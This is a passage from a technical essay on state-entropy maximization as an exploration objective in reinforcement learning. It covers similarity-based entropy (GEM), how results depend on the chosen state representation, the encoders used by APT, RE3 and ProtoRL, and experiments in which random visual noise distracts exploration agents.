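Guo, Azar and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Entropic Exploration*, use a version of entropy in which two states can be partly the same. It requires a *similarity function* k(x, x′), which is 1 for identical states and 0 for wholly different ones:

$$H_k(d) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d}\Big[\ln\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim d}\,k(x,x')\Big]$$

The inner average measures how similar state x is to the states the agent visits, and it replaces the probability d(x). If k is 1 for identical states and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to ordinary entropy.

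Suppose any two patterns in the decorated room have a similarity of 1, and any two different rooms have a similarity of 0. P then scores 2 bits and Q scores 0, even though the state still records the patterns. If the similarity between patterns is 0.5, P scores 2.21 bits and Q scores 0.83. P stays ahead as long as this similarity is above about 0.04, so in this example the tour of the rooms wins even if the designer treats the patterns as only slightly alike.

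Guo and colleagues present this grouping as an advantage. If the similarity function groups unimportant states together, the best policy visits them less often than important ones. A hallway listed as fifty states gets no more time than a single room if its states are all fully similar, but somebody has to decide that they are.

Optimizing H_k directly is awkward because the average is inside the logarithm, so a small sample gives a biased estimate. Guo and colleagues introduce a second function, g, and maximize

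$$\mathbb{E}[\ln g(x)] - \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')\,g(x)] + 1$$

over g and the policy together. For a fixed policy, the best g(x) is 1 divided by the average similarity of x to the agent's visits, and with that g the expression equals H_k. Both averages are now outside the logarithm, so pairs of visited states give an unbiased estimate. The method, called GEM, can then train the policy and g at the same time.

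### What happens when entropy picks the similarity

One could also learn the similarity function k by maximizing the same objective. Guo and colleagues prove that if the number of states is finite, the objective is highest when k is 1 for identical states and 0 for all other pairs. This is because lowering the similarity of any two different visited states lowers an average inside the logarithm, which raises the objective. The result is ordinary entropy, which treats states that differ only in wallpaper as entirely different.

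An experiment with continuous states used a fixed one-dimensional distribution with two peaks, a mixture of two normal distributions. There was no policy to train, and the method only had to recover the shape of the distribution. With the fixed similarity e^(−2|x − x′|), it learned a close approximation. In a second version, a neural network f mapped each point to a new space, and similarity was defined by distance in that space, as e^(−‖f(x) − f(x′)‖). When f was trained to maximize the objective, the learned distribution was flat, because the network had stretched the space around the two peaks and compressed it elsewhere until the data looked uniform. The position scale in the corridor example similarly made lingering at the entrance count as even coverage.

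This failure isn't specific to neural networks. Adding detail to a discrete description never lowers the entropy, so the description that records everything always scores highest. With continuous features, scaling up all distances raises the entropy without limit. Requiring the features to stay within a box of fixed size prevents this, but a suitable map can still spread the visits of practically any policy evenly over the box. With a separate map for each, the slow and the fast policy would both score as close to the maximum as the maps allowed, and the objective could no longer be used to choose between them. Minimizing entropy over descriptions fails in the opposite way, since the description with the lowest entropy merges everything into a single state.

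State entropy measures only how evenly an agent visits states, so it cannot be used to choose how those states are described. Something else has to determine which differences between states count.

### Whether a neutral description exists

A defender of the objective can accept all this and still deny that choosing a description of states requires a purpose, because the environment itself might have a natural description that doesn't depend on what anyone wants to do there.

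To find neutral reference measures, Jaynes argued that if someone is completely ignorant of a quantity's scale, changing its units should leave their state of knowledge unchanged. For a positive quantity such as speed, this means m(v) must be proportional to 1/v. That reference has the same form for speed, squared speed and every other power, so it would settle the dispute between the two engineers.

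But this reference would make a strange exploration target. It gives equal weight to every factor of ten, so the robot should spend as much time between 1 and 10 millimetres per second as between 10 and 100. There is no slowest speed above zero, so the total weight is infinite and no policy is best. Vigneaux remarks that maximizing entropy is well defined when the reference has a finite total. Cutting off speeds below a micrometre per second gives a best policy, but that policy spends half its time moving at less than a millimetre per second. Robot builders are not ignorant of scale in Jaynes's sense, since they know the top speed and usually know that moving that slowly is useless. Jaynes wrote that merely specifying complete ignorance is too vague to determine a reference. Someone also has to say which changes would leave the problem the same.

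The environment's own dynamics are a more promising candidate. Guo and colleagues add a term to the training of f that pulls consecutive states together, while the entropy objective pushes states apart. Distances between features then roughly reflect how many steps separate two states, without reference to any task. They tested this in a two-room grid world with a square that took one of 65,536 colours at random at every step. With the extra term, the agent learned to reach a goal in the second room as well as it did when the square was absent. Without the term, it did no better than random actions, because the colours were a much larger source of entropy than its position. The term works here because any colour can follow any other, so all the colours end up close together.

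This is good evidence that the dynamics can remove fast noise without anyone labelling it as noise. Slow variation is harder to remove. With twenty idle switches that the agent flips one at a time, two opposite settings are twenty steps apart, as far as two places at opposite ends of a long room. An important change, such as breaking a vase, may take only one step. Guo and colleagues note that their term treats a one-way transition much like a two-way transition with a probability of one half, so an intact vase and a broken one may count as close together. The number of steps between two states is often a reasonable guess at how much the difference matters, but it can be badly wrong.

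The designer must also decide how quickly similarity falls with distance. With three positions in a row, suppose the similarity between the two ends is the square of that between neighbours. If neighbours have a similarity of 0.1, H_k is highest when the agent spends 31% of its time in the middle and 34.5% at each end. If they have a similarity of 0.9, the middle gets only 4.8%, because being there is almost the same as being at either end. Guo and colleagues saw this effect in the two-room environment. With large distances between features, the agent covered each room almost evenly. With medium distances it favoured the edges of the rooms, and with small ones it had no incentive to leave a single path. They recommend coarse settings for very large environments, where visiting everything is impossible. The dynamics were the same in all three cases, so the right setting could not have been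 determined from them. Guo and colleagues also write that learning a meaningful similarity function may in general require domain knowledge.

A stricter kind of neutrality would require the same results under every description. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, studied this requirement for methods that draw conclusions from incomplete information, including maximum entropy. Their opening example is an object about which nothing is known. If the only listed property is "colourful", maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that the object is colourful. If the list instead contains red, blue and green, and colourful means having at least one of them, the probability is 7/8, because only one of the eight combinations has no colour. This dependence on the list also weakens the hidden-goal argument for even visits, which gives every listed state the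 same chance of containing the goal.

Halpern and Koller prove that a method whose conclusions never depend on the representation can conclude almost nothing beyond what follows logically from its information. It cannot even assume by default that two unrelated facts are independent. Similarly, since either of two policies can have the higher state entropy under some description, a ranking that had to hold under every description could not order them. Halpern and Koller propose requiring the same conclusions only across a limited class of changes in representation. They would let someone replace "colourful" with "red, blue or green", but not "red" with "sparrow". This excludes absurd descriptions while keeping useful conclusions, but someone who knows what the words mean has to choose the class.

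Shannon took a similar decision for granted in *Communication in the Presence of Noise* (1949), where he treated all signals that are equivalent for the destination as a single point. The ear, for example, barely detects certain shifts in the timing of a sound's component waves (their phase). If it detected none of them, an engineer could describe speech with half as many numbers. Shannon thought television viewers were sensitive to any change in the signal, so no television signals could be grouped together.

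## Encoders in use and what each counts as a difference

An agent that sees through a camera needs an encoder to turn each image into features. The agent then maximizes the spread of those features. *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) points out that raw pixels are unsuitable because no agent could visit all possible images. Aubret and colleagues add that nearest-neighbour rewards rely heavily on learned features in which distance is meaningful. The methods below all reward distance from earlier visits, and they differ mainly in where the features come from.

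Most of these methods do not train the encoder directly on the entropy reward. This avoids the collapse that Guo and colleagues saw when they trained the similarity function on the entropy objective. But the encoder still learns from whatever images the agent collects. Yarats and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, since the encoder needs varied data to learn good features and the agent needs good features to collect varied data.

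### Coordinates picked by a designer

If a simulator reports joint angles and speeds, the state contains only the quantities that a person chose, so a change in the wallpaper earns no exploration reward. Laskin and colleagues note that the task designer supplies this representation, which they call near-optimal.

The 2021 benchmark URLB tested eight methods with coordinates and with images, and compared each score with that of an agent fully trained on the task from the same kind of input. The best methods reached 40–70% of that level. Most methods lost 20–50% when they used images instead of coordinates, and the losses were largest for the four-legged robot and the robot arm. Some of this loss probably comes from learning the task itself from images, because agents without any pre-training also did worse with them. The two entropy methods, APT and ProtoRL, did best with coordinates, but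 a prediction-error method did best with images. In 9 of 18 experiments, performance stayed flat or fell as pre-training went on.

### A network that nobody trains

*State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (Seo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces RE3, which uses a convolutional network, the standard type for images, with fixed random weights. Its reward is like APT's and is based on the distance to the third-nearest neighbour in this network's features. The policy has a separate network, which learns. Because the encoder's features never change, the program can store them once and compare each state with everything in memory.

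A single random layer shows why untrained features can be useful at all. Suppose the layer is linear, with m outputs and independent weights that have mean 0 and variance σ². For two images x and x′,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wx - Wx'\rVert^2 = m\,\sigma^2\,\lVert x - x'\rVert^2$$

so on average the layer preserves the distances between raw images, up to a constant. Similar images get similar features. But a difference counts according to how many pixels it changes and by how much. If a robot's step changes 200 pixels, and a new picture on a wall display changes 1,000 pixels by the same amount each, the new picture counts as √5 ≈ 2.2 times as far. A convolutional network has several layers and is not linear, and Seo and colleagues think that its structure alone extracts more useful features than this.

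They checked this on a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper. For a sample of images, the nearest neighbours under random features looked much like the nearest neighbours by the robot's true coordinates. They also pre-trained hoppers from images for 500,000 steps and then estimated the entropy of the coordinates, which the agents had never seen. It was higher with random features than with two kinds of learned features. (The "true state" in both tests is again a designer's list, so the result shows that random features agree with that list.)

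In another test, the background colour changed at random. Images that were neighbours by raw pixels shared a background colour, while neighbours by the averaged features of several random networks showed the robot in a similar posture. This is encouraging, but the test only shows which stored images count as close, not what an agent would do if it were rewarded for changing the background.

### A list of changes to ignore

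Liu and Abbeel's method, APT, learns its features by contrastive training. It makes two altered copies of each image in a batch, using small random shifts and colour changes. It then adjusts the network so that copies of the same image have more similar features than copies of different images. The resulting encoder represents each image as 15 numbers.

A person has to choose the alterations, which in effect list the differences that should not count. Ignoring colour does little harm to a walking robot, but it would remove the information a robot needs to sort fruit by ripeness. Ignoring small shifts of the whole picture is harmless if the camera is fixed, but if the camera is mounted on the robot, such a shift may be the only sign that the robot has moved.

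Any difference that isn't on the list can count. If two images show the robot in the same posture but different pictures on a screen, training pushes their features apart. A changing screen even makes training easier, because it helps distinguish images that would otherwise look alike.

The list also has to suit the input. In MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, the agent receives a grid of codes instead of a picture, and shifting or recolouring codes makes no sense. Seo and colleagues found that random features worked well there but contrastive features worked badly.

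Liu and Abbeel pre-trained APT on Atari games for 250 million steps without rewards, then trained it for 100,000 steps with rewards. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert human scores 100, APT's median score over 26 games was about 21 points higher than that of DrQ, the image-based learner it builds on, which had no pre-training.

Contrastive training already tends to spread features evenly, but in Ms. Pac-Man the entropy reward clearly accounted for much of the exploration. When Liu and Abbeel replaced it with a reward for staying alive, the agent with the entropy reward reached nearly 27 times as many distinct states of the game's memory as the agent without it.

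### Prototypes that carry over to the next frame

Yarats and colleagues train the encoder of ProtoRL together with 512 prototypes, which are reference points in the feature space. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The network assigns the current frame a probability for each prototype.
2. A slowly updated copy of the network does the same for the next frame, and an adjustment gives every prototype an equal share of the batch.
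3. Training pushes the probabilities for the current frame towards those for the next one.

Both frames also get small random shifts, as in APT, but no colour changes. The reward is the distance to the third-nearest of 2,048 stored states, which the program draws equally from the prototypes' clusters.

Matching successive frames should favour differences that last. If a screen shows a new random picture at every step, the current picture doesn't help predict the next one, so sorting frames by picture doesn't help the training. If the screen changes only once every 100 steps, sorting by picture predicts the next frame correctly 99 times in 100. Training should therefore push ProtoRL's encoder to discard fast noise but not slow noise. The term Guo and colleagues use to pull consecutive states together works similarly.

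If each prototype received exactly an equal share of the agent's visits, a room where the agent spent 90% of its time would get about 90% of the prototypes, and staying there could be mistaken for coverage. This doesn't seem to have happened in practice. Yarats and colleagues divided the robots' true coordinates into a grid and computed the entropy of all stored visits, which was higher for ProtoRL than for the other methods.

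Yarats and colleagues also tested ProtoRL on eight control tasks, with 500,000 steps of exploration followed by 500,000 steps of learning the task. ProtoRL beat APT on all eight and a prediction-error method on seven. It beat DrQ on six, even though DrQ had trained on the task for a million steps. But ProtoRL differs from APT both in its features and in the stored states it uses for comparison, and they had to write their own version of APT, so the result can't be credited to the encoder alone.

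### Predicting the agent's own action

An encoder can also learn by predicting which action the agent took between two successive images from their features. Clouds passing a window don't help with this prediction, so this training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with encoders that learn to reproduce the whole image, which tend to keep irrelevant details and are sensitive to noise. They make this comparison for prediction-error rewards, but the same features can be used for an entropy reward, as in the version of APT in URLB. That version uses 512 features trained to predict both the action and the next features, instead of contrastive features, so results for "APT" in different papers can come from different encoders.

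Features trained to predict the agent's actions keep information about what the agent controls, even when it matters to no one. Flipping one of the twenty idle switches visibly changes the panel, and the change reveals which switch the agent flipped, so training pushes the encoder to represent the switches.

The encoder can also lose basic information such as the agent's position. Suppose an agent steps left or right along a corridor, away from the walls, and the encoder numbers the cells 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on. A step right always adds 1 (counting 0 as the successor of 2) and a step left always subtracts 1, so consecutive features determine the action, and the current feature and action determine the next feature. But an agent that paced back and forth across four neighbouring cells would spend a third of its time in each of the three feature values. It would therefore reach the maximum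 entropy, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, however long the corridor was. A trained network may not learn this encoding, but the training objective allows it.

### The internal state of a world model

A world model is a network that learns to predict what will happen after each action. Its internal state summarizes what the agent has seen so far, and an entropy reward can measure distances between these states. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, November 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of this kind. It tests 24 intrinsic rewards, including versions of APT, RE3 and ProtoRL, with the world model Dreamer. All the rewards take the same part of Dreamer's internal state as input, though some pass it through another encoder first.

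The world model's internal state keeps different information depending on how the model is trained. The standard version learns to reproduce each observation, which encourages it to represent a large screen in the picture even if the screen is useless, although another part of the training favours states that are easy to predict. A second version predicts an encoding of the next observation, so its training does less to preserve unpredictable information. A third matches its internal state to an encoding of the current observation and discourages redundant features.

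No version was best in every case. For a simulated walker, the third version could transfer well to new tasks when the agent received joint readings. When the agent received images, the standard version worked particularly well with entropy and prediction-based rewards. The policy for each task trains on experience generated by the same world model, so these results don't separate the model's effect on exploration from its effect on task learning.

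Keller and colleagues' results also show how much benchmarks have changed since 2021. On 25 control tasks with joint readings, many methods matched a task-trained agent without practicing the task. In Craftax, a gathering and crafting game that the agent sees as images, the best method reached 51% of a task-trained agent's performance. Many entropy methods were no better there than exploring with random actions.

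The features still made a large difference within the entropy family. Over nine settings, ProtoRL gained 25.8% on average, while the version of APT lost 1.7%. Keller and colleagues conclude that entropy estimates benefit from features learned specifically from stored experience, whereas Dreamer's own state was good enough for prediction-error rewards. ProtoRL and the version of APT again differ in how they choose comparison states as well as in their features.

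A learned internal state also changes during training, even if the environment does not. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) found that a Dreamer agent rewarded for novelty kept changing a few dimensions of its learned states, which made them count as new although the agent was not exploring more. A distance-based entropy reward could rise in the same way, but RE3 prevents this by keeping its features fixed.

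### Changing only the encoder

Comparisons that keep the entropy reward and change only the features would show most directly how much the encoder matters. They seem to be rare, and a different encoder performed best in each of the two clearest ones.

Seo and colleagues added the same type of entropy reward to an ordinary task reward on simulated robots, with five runs per method. Random features led to faster learning than contrastive features, action-predicting features, or features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Seo and colleagues attribute this to stability, because the random features stayed fixed while the contrastive and action-predicting features changed during training. But the ImageNet features also stayed fixed, so stability can't be the whole explanation. Seo and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet features did worse because photographs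 look too different from the simulator's images.

Liu and Abbeel found the reverse. The table shows human-normalized scores on the 26 Atari games:

| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| APT with its contrastive encoder | 47.5 | 69.6 |
| APT with a fixed random encoder | 33.2 | 41.1 |
| APT without contrastive training or altered images | 21.2 | 28.1 |
| DrQ without pre-training | 26.8 | 35.7 |

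Replacing the contrastive encoder with a random one lowered the median by 14 points, about two thirds of APT's lead over DrQ. The comparison with DrQ is rough, because APT also uses a slightly different network and more training updates. On the full set of 57 games, leaving out contrastive training and altered images lowered the median less, from 33.4 to 28.7.

Seo and colleagues also found random features better than contrastive ones on six Atari games, so the choice of Atari doesn't explain the disagreement. But their agents had a task reward from the start, while Liu and Abbeel's first explored for 250 million steps without one, which gives an encoder far more time to learn. Whether the policy shares the reward's encoder may matter more. RE3's policy has its own trained network, so changing the random encoder affects only the reward. APT's policy appears to share the encoder, in which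 case a random one also gives the policy worse input, and some of the 14 points would come from that rather than from exploration.

Both experiments support the claim that performance depends heavily on the encoder, but they can't establish a general ranking of encoders. They measured performance on walking, hopping and Atari games, and an encoder that suits those tasks could be useless for others. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) ran APT, ProtoRL and RE3 in the same simulated fruit fly, but they compared the agents with real flies and didn't isolate the effect of the encoder.

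### One robot on a plain background

Defenders of state entropy can reply that meaningless variation is a minor problem in these benchmarks. The camera usually shows a single robot against a plain background, so nearly every pixel that changes belongs to the robot or depends on its movement. Maximizing the spread of almost any reasonable encoder's features should therefore produce varied movement.

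This is largely right, and it probably explains how an untrained network can compete with trained ones. But the defence depends on someone having already removed the variation that doesn't matter. The simulator's builder left out the television, the pets and the traffic outside, just as a designer who picks coordinates leaves out the wallpaper. Success in such a simulator is therefore good evidence that the objective works once irrelevant variation has been removed, but weak evidence that it works otherwise. Laskin and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are far from the visual complexity of real robotics.

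Later progress on URLB doesn't remove this limitation. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports near-optimal scores from images with a world model, a year after Laskin and colleagues found the benchmark unsolved. But it identifies a main limitation of URLB, which is that the environment is almost identical during pre-training and the later tasks. The method also held up on a second benchmark with visual differences and other disturbances, though the paper still calls for additional precautions before real-world use.

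Even when the picture is clean, state entropy does not distinguish the robot's movements that matter from those that don't. A walker thrashing about on the floor can produce as many distinct postures as one that walks, so maximizing the entropy of postures does not favor walking. In Craftax, a step shifts almost the whole view, while crafting a pickaxe adds one small icon to the inventory. Features that measure distance by how much of the picture changes would treat the step as the larger difference, even though the pickaxe opens up new parts of the game. This may be one reason entropy methods did poorly there, though Keller and colleagues attribute the game's difficulty mainly to its demands on memory and planning.

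## What agents do when meaningless variation is available

The benchmarks in the previous section mostly leave out meaningless variation. A few experiments add it, usually by putting random images in an environment that agents can already explore without them. Only one of the experiments below compared agents trained on a state-entropy reward with and without such a distraction. The others used related rewards, such as prediction error or distance from remembered states, so failures of those rewards are only indirect evidence of what state entropy might do.

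### New colours on demand

*CIG*, a paper from May 2026, proposes a new exploration reward and compares it with six others, including APT, the nearest-neighbour entropy reward. It tests each reward on twelve tasks, with five runs per task. All the agents use the same world model and learning algorithm, so only the reward differs. No agent receives a task reward. On the six MiniGrid tasks, the paper counts how often an agent completes the task anyway, and on the six robot tasks it measures how much of the environment the agent covers.

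Five of the twelve tasks are noisy versions of others. In these, one action randomly recolours part of the picture, and the new colours stay until the agent takes that action again.

| Task | What changes colour | Action that changes it | APT without noise | APT with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeyCorridor: fetch a key, unlock a door, pick up an object | Floor in view | "Drop" | About as many successes as CIG | Near zero |
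| MultiRoom: pass through seven rooms | An orb | "Drop" | Fewer successes than CIG | Near zero |
| ObstructedMaze: find hidden keys, clear blocked doors | Floor in view | "Drop" | About twice as many successes as CIG | Near zero |
| AntMaze: walk a four-legged robot through a maze | Walls | One part of the movement command | Low coverage | Almost no progress from the start |
| Puzzle: press buttons with a robot arm | The robot itself | Pressing the centre button | About the same coverage as CIG | Moderately lower coverage |

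State entropy achieved its best result in ObstructedMaze without noise. The keys, boxes and doors are spread over the maze, and the paper attributes APT's lead to even coverage happening to suit this layout. With recoloured floors available, APT lost its lead and almost never completed the task.

Agents trained with CIG or an older reward called Plan2Explore still completed all three maze tasks with the same kind of world model. This suggests that the other rewards did not fail simply because the noise made the shared world model useless. Both CIG and Plan2Explore reward disagreement between several predictors.

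CIG trains five networks to predict the next internal state of the world model, and the agent earns more where their predictions differ. If the next colours are random, the best that any of the networks can do is predict the average. After enough training they all predict roughly the same thing, and recolouring the floor earns almost nothing. CIG also reduces the reward for a step if earlier steps in the same imagined run already revealed the same disagreement:

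$$r_t = \ln\big(K_{tt} + c - R_t\big)$$

Here K_tt is the disagreement at step t, c is an estimate of unavoidable noise, and R_t is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps account for. If c is 1 and the first step has a disagreement of 9, the reward is ln 10 ≈ 2.30. If the second step repeats the same disagreement, R_t is 81/10 and the reward falls to ln 1.9 ≈ 0.64. For an equally large but unrelated disagreement, the reward would be 2.30 again, and for a step on which all five networks make the same prediction, it is ln 1 = 0. Plan2Explore also rewards disagreement but doesn't reduce the reward for repeats. CIG had more successes than Plan2Explore on all three noisy mazes.

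Results were less uniform in the two robot tasks. In AntMaze, APT never got beyond the first part of the maze, even without added noise. The robot has to learn to walk before it can cover any ground, and it may have satisfied the reward just by varying its leg positions in place, though the paper doesn't test this. In the button puzzle, the noise did much less damage than in the mazes. Only one of the nine buttons triggers the noise, and an agent that presses buttons for any reason is also exploring the puzzle.

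These results are strong evidence that a common form of the entropy reward can fail badly when random imagery is available, but they don't show that every form would. The developers of a competing method made the comparison, and they ran the other rewards with their published default settings, without further tuning. The version of APT tested here also differs from the original. It measures distances between internal states of the world model, within a batch of imagined runs of only 15 steps. This world model learns to reproduce the whole picture, which encourages it to represent the floor colours. Liu and Abbeel's original encoder learned to ignore small colour changes, so it might have reacted less to a recoloured floor, but it might also have had trouble with the maze's coloured keys.

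### Covering the floor without completing the task

Measurements in *CIG* suggest that the distracted agents move around the maze rather than standing still and changing the colours over and over. For each maze, the paper calculates the entropy of an agent's visits to the grid cells within an episode and averages it over the last tenth of training. In the noisy ObstructedMaze, APT had the highest entropy of the six rewards in this analysis, about 2.75, and almost no successes. If the figure is in nats, it equals the entropy of visits divided evenly among about 16 cells.

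The paper attributes this to distractor states using up APT's additional coverage. But visits to grid cells record only where the agent is, and recolouring the floor adds no cells, so the agent must have kept moving around the maze. This fits the earlier example of a remote control that the agent carries, since new colours are available everywhere and the agent has no reason to stay in one place.

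The agent failed to handle the objects in the right order. Opening a box or picking up a key changes a small part of the picture, while recolouring the floor changes much of it. Distances between features that reflect the whole picture may therefore have depended far more on the colours than on the steps that matter for the task. This is a conjecture, since nobody measured those distances.

Even without noise, covering the floor is not enough to solve these tasks. E3B, which rewards features that the current episode has not yet covered, had the highest or nearly the highest entropy in five of the six MiniGrid settings, but its success counts were among the lowest in all six. CIG had lower entropy than both APT and E3B in every setting, yet it had the most successes in all but ObstructedMaze without noise, where APT had the most.

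The button puzzle shows a milder version of the same thing. Pressing a button switches it and its neighbours on or off, and the nine buttons have 512 possible settings. Without noise, APT's and CIG's agents saw about the same share of these settings, but APT's flipped buttons about ten times as often in the same number of steps. Many of the flips led back to settings they had already seen. The extra flips do no harm in this simulation if the only aim is to see every setting, but they would add wear to a real robot arm.

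### Rewards based on remembered states

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (September 2025) tests more kinds of noise, but none of its rewards maximizes state entropy. Most are based on prediction error or on disagreement between models. The closest to state-entropy maximization is EDT, which rewards the distance from a new state to the nearest state stored from the current episode. This resembles APT's reward with a single neighbour, but EDT doesn't take the logarithm, and its learned distance reflects how long it takes to get from one state to another. The paper's own method, LPM, rewards learning progress, which is the drop in a prediction model's error since its last update.

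A test with pictures of handwritten digits measures the rewards separately from behaviour. The same picture always follows a picture of a 0, while a random picture of a digit from 2 to 9 follows a picture of a 1. LPM's reward for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps, but EDT kept giving the random transition the higher reward throughout the test.

The main exploration test runs each reward ten times in a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. Without noise, EDT covered the most, 1,276 places on average. In one noisy version, a wall in the middle room shows new random pixels at every step. In the other, choosing to do nothing replaces the agent's view with a random photograph. LPM covered the most in both, with 1,434 places in the pixel version and 1,340 in the photograph version. All the other rewards, including EDT, lost coverage when there was noise, especially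 with the photographs.

A smaller test measures the losses. A car in a valley has to explore combinations of position and speed, which the paper divides into 100 cells. The noisy version adds a component to the car's action, and when that component is above zero, the car freezes and the agent sees random numbers. The table shows the share of cells covered, averaged over five runs, for five of the seven rewards.

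| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM (learning progress) | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble (disagreement between models) | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT (distance from remembered states) | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND (novelty, explained below) | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| IDF (prediction error in action-predicting features) | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

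Part of each loss comes from the noise freezing the car. An agent that chose the extra component at random, evenly around zero, would lose half its steps even if the noise didn't attract it. The gap between LPM and the ensemble in the noisy version is also small compared with the variation between runs. But freezing can hardly explain why IDF did so much worse than the others. Features that predict the agent's own action can leave out only noise that the agent doesn't cause. Here the agent causes the noise, and a set of random numbers reveals that it took the noisy action. An entropy reward that uses such features could have the same weakness, though the paper does not test one.

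### When the measure of exploration counts the noise

Coverage is the usual measure for comparing exploration methods, but it depends on how states are described, just as entropy does. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, for example, studies two goal-reaching agents. One, SGCRL, learns only to reach a given goal. The other gets a reward for reaching the goal plus a novelty bonus called RND (random network distillation). RND trains one network to imitate another that has fixed random weights, and the bonus is the imitation error, which is large for unfamiliar states. This bonus is not state entropy, although both favour states that the agent has rarely seen.

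The maze has four rooms and 121 floor cells. The noisy version adds the coordinate that is random in one room and zero elsewhere. The study divides this coordinate into intervals as well, which raises the number of cells to 371. After 300,000 steps, the novelty agent had covered 91% of them and the goal-reaching agent 36%. Without the noise, the novelty agent covered 82% and the goal-reaching agent 90%.

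The study counts the goal-reaching agent's 36% coverage of the noisy maze as better exploration than the novelty agent's 91%, because most of the additional cells are noise. By the usual standard, the novelty agent explored far better. The sizes of the two grids imply that the noisy room has 25 floor cells with 11 intervals each, or 275 of the 371 cells. An agent that never left this room could therefore reach 74%, while an agent that visited every floor cell in the maze exactly once would reach 33%. So the goal-reaching agent's 36% is compatible with having seen nearly the whole floor, and the novelty agent's 91% implies that it saw between 73% and 100% of the floor. The published coverage figures don't determine which agent saw more of it.

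Time and success rate are more informative here. The novelty agent spent roughly two to four times as much of its time in the noisy room, even after it had found the goal. The noise lowered its success rate by about 11%, compared with about 8% for the goal-reaching agent. The distraction affected success far less than the coverage figures might suggest.

A second version replaces the noise with a third dimension the agent can move through freely. The start and the goal are both at height zero, so moving up or down is useless for the task, much like flipping the idle switches. The novelty agent covered 65% of the 1,331 cells and the goal-reaching agent covered 40%. Only 121 of the cells are at height zero, so even the goal-reaching agent visited at least 400 cells that the task didn't require.

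### Does high entropy resemble human play?

A defender of the objective could argue that these distractions are contrived, and that in ordinary environments agents with high entropy do roughly what a curious person would do. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) found some support for this in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*. They recorded seven agents in each of three Atari games and five agents in Minecraft, a 3D block-building game, for a total of 26 combinations of agent and game. They shrank every picture to 8 × 8 pixels with four levels of brightness and calculated the entropy of the pictures each agent saw over its lifetime. They measured similarity to human play as the share of pictures seen by both the agent and human players, out of all the pictures seen by either.

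The correlation between entropy and human similarity was 0.89, compared with 0.67 between task reward and human similarity and 0.54 between entropy and task reward. The entropy measured was state entropy, using a very coarse description of the states, but none of the agents was trained to maximize it. Four of the seven types used novelty or prediction-error rewards, and the others were an agent trained only on the task, one that acted at random and one that never did anything.

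The agent that never did anything accounts for much of the correlation. It had the lowest entropy and the lowest human similarity in every game. Without it, the correlation in the values that Matusch and colleagues published falls from 0.96 to 0.80 in Breakout, from 0.89 to 0.62 in Seaquest, and from 0.83 to 0.05 in Montezuma's Revenge. With six agents per game these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that entropy separates active agents from an inactive one more reliably than it identifies the most human-like active agent. The similarity measure may also favour high entropy, since an agent that sees more different pictures has more chances to match a human one. A second measure, which accounts for how often each picture appears, lowered the overall correlation to 0.77. The largest overlap between any agent and the human players was only 3.5% of the pictures in a game.

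In Minecraft, the agent that acted at random had the highest entropy. Its 12 million frames had an entropy of 16.23 nats, equivalent to about 11 million equally frequent pictures, so it almost never saw the same picture twice. Matusch and colleagues suspect that random camera movement caused this, which would be the same problem as with the rescue robot's camera. Among the four agents that did anything, the one most similar to human players had the lowest entropy.

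An agent can have higher entropy than another and still do worse at a task. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms with keys and traps, an agent trained only on RND's novelty bonus had the highest entropy, 8.44 nats. An agent trained on both the bonus and the game's reward had lower entropy, 7.49 nats, but it earned about 20 times as much reward per step and played most like humans.

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let 26 children, aged eight and older, and 24 adults play a version of Crafter for up to 20 minutes without telling them what the game was about. They also trained agents for a million steps, with 13 runs for each of three rewards: APT, a novelty reward called NovelD, and a reward for the game's achievements, such as collecting materials and making tools. Players with higher state entropy unlocked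 more achievements. The correlations were statistically significant, but the paper's text does not give their sizes. Empowerment, a measure of how much a player's actions influence what happens next, also correlated with achievements, while a measure of information gain did not.

This result depends heavily on how states are described. Lidayan and colleagues recorded only what the player was facing, what was in the inventory, and any improvement in health, food, water or energy. They chose this description partly to exclude meaningless variation, such as slightly different positions of trees, and they left out steps in which the player only moved. A player who makes a pickaxe can then have inventories that a player without one cannot, so progress in the game tends to raise the entropy almost by definition. Lidayan and colleagues warn that their measures are sensitive to the description. Their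 finding is good evidence that successful players pass through a wide variety of situations that people consider different, but it provides little evidence about whether people seek variety in the raw picture.

The agents trained with APT make the difference between descriptions visible. Of the three kinds of trained agents, they had the lowest entropy in the researchers' description, although APT was the only one of the three rewards designed to increase entropy. The agents trained on achievements scored higher. APT maximized the spread of its own features, and the result was apparently not a wide variety of inventories and objects. (An algorithm that failed to maximize its reward would be another possible explanation.)

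Entropy rose quickly early in play and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily throughout. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that seeking new states may be useful early on and that gaining control over the environment matters more later.

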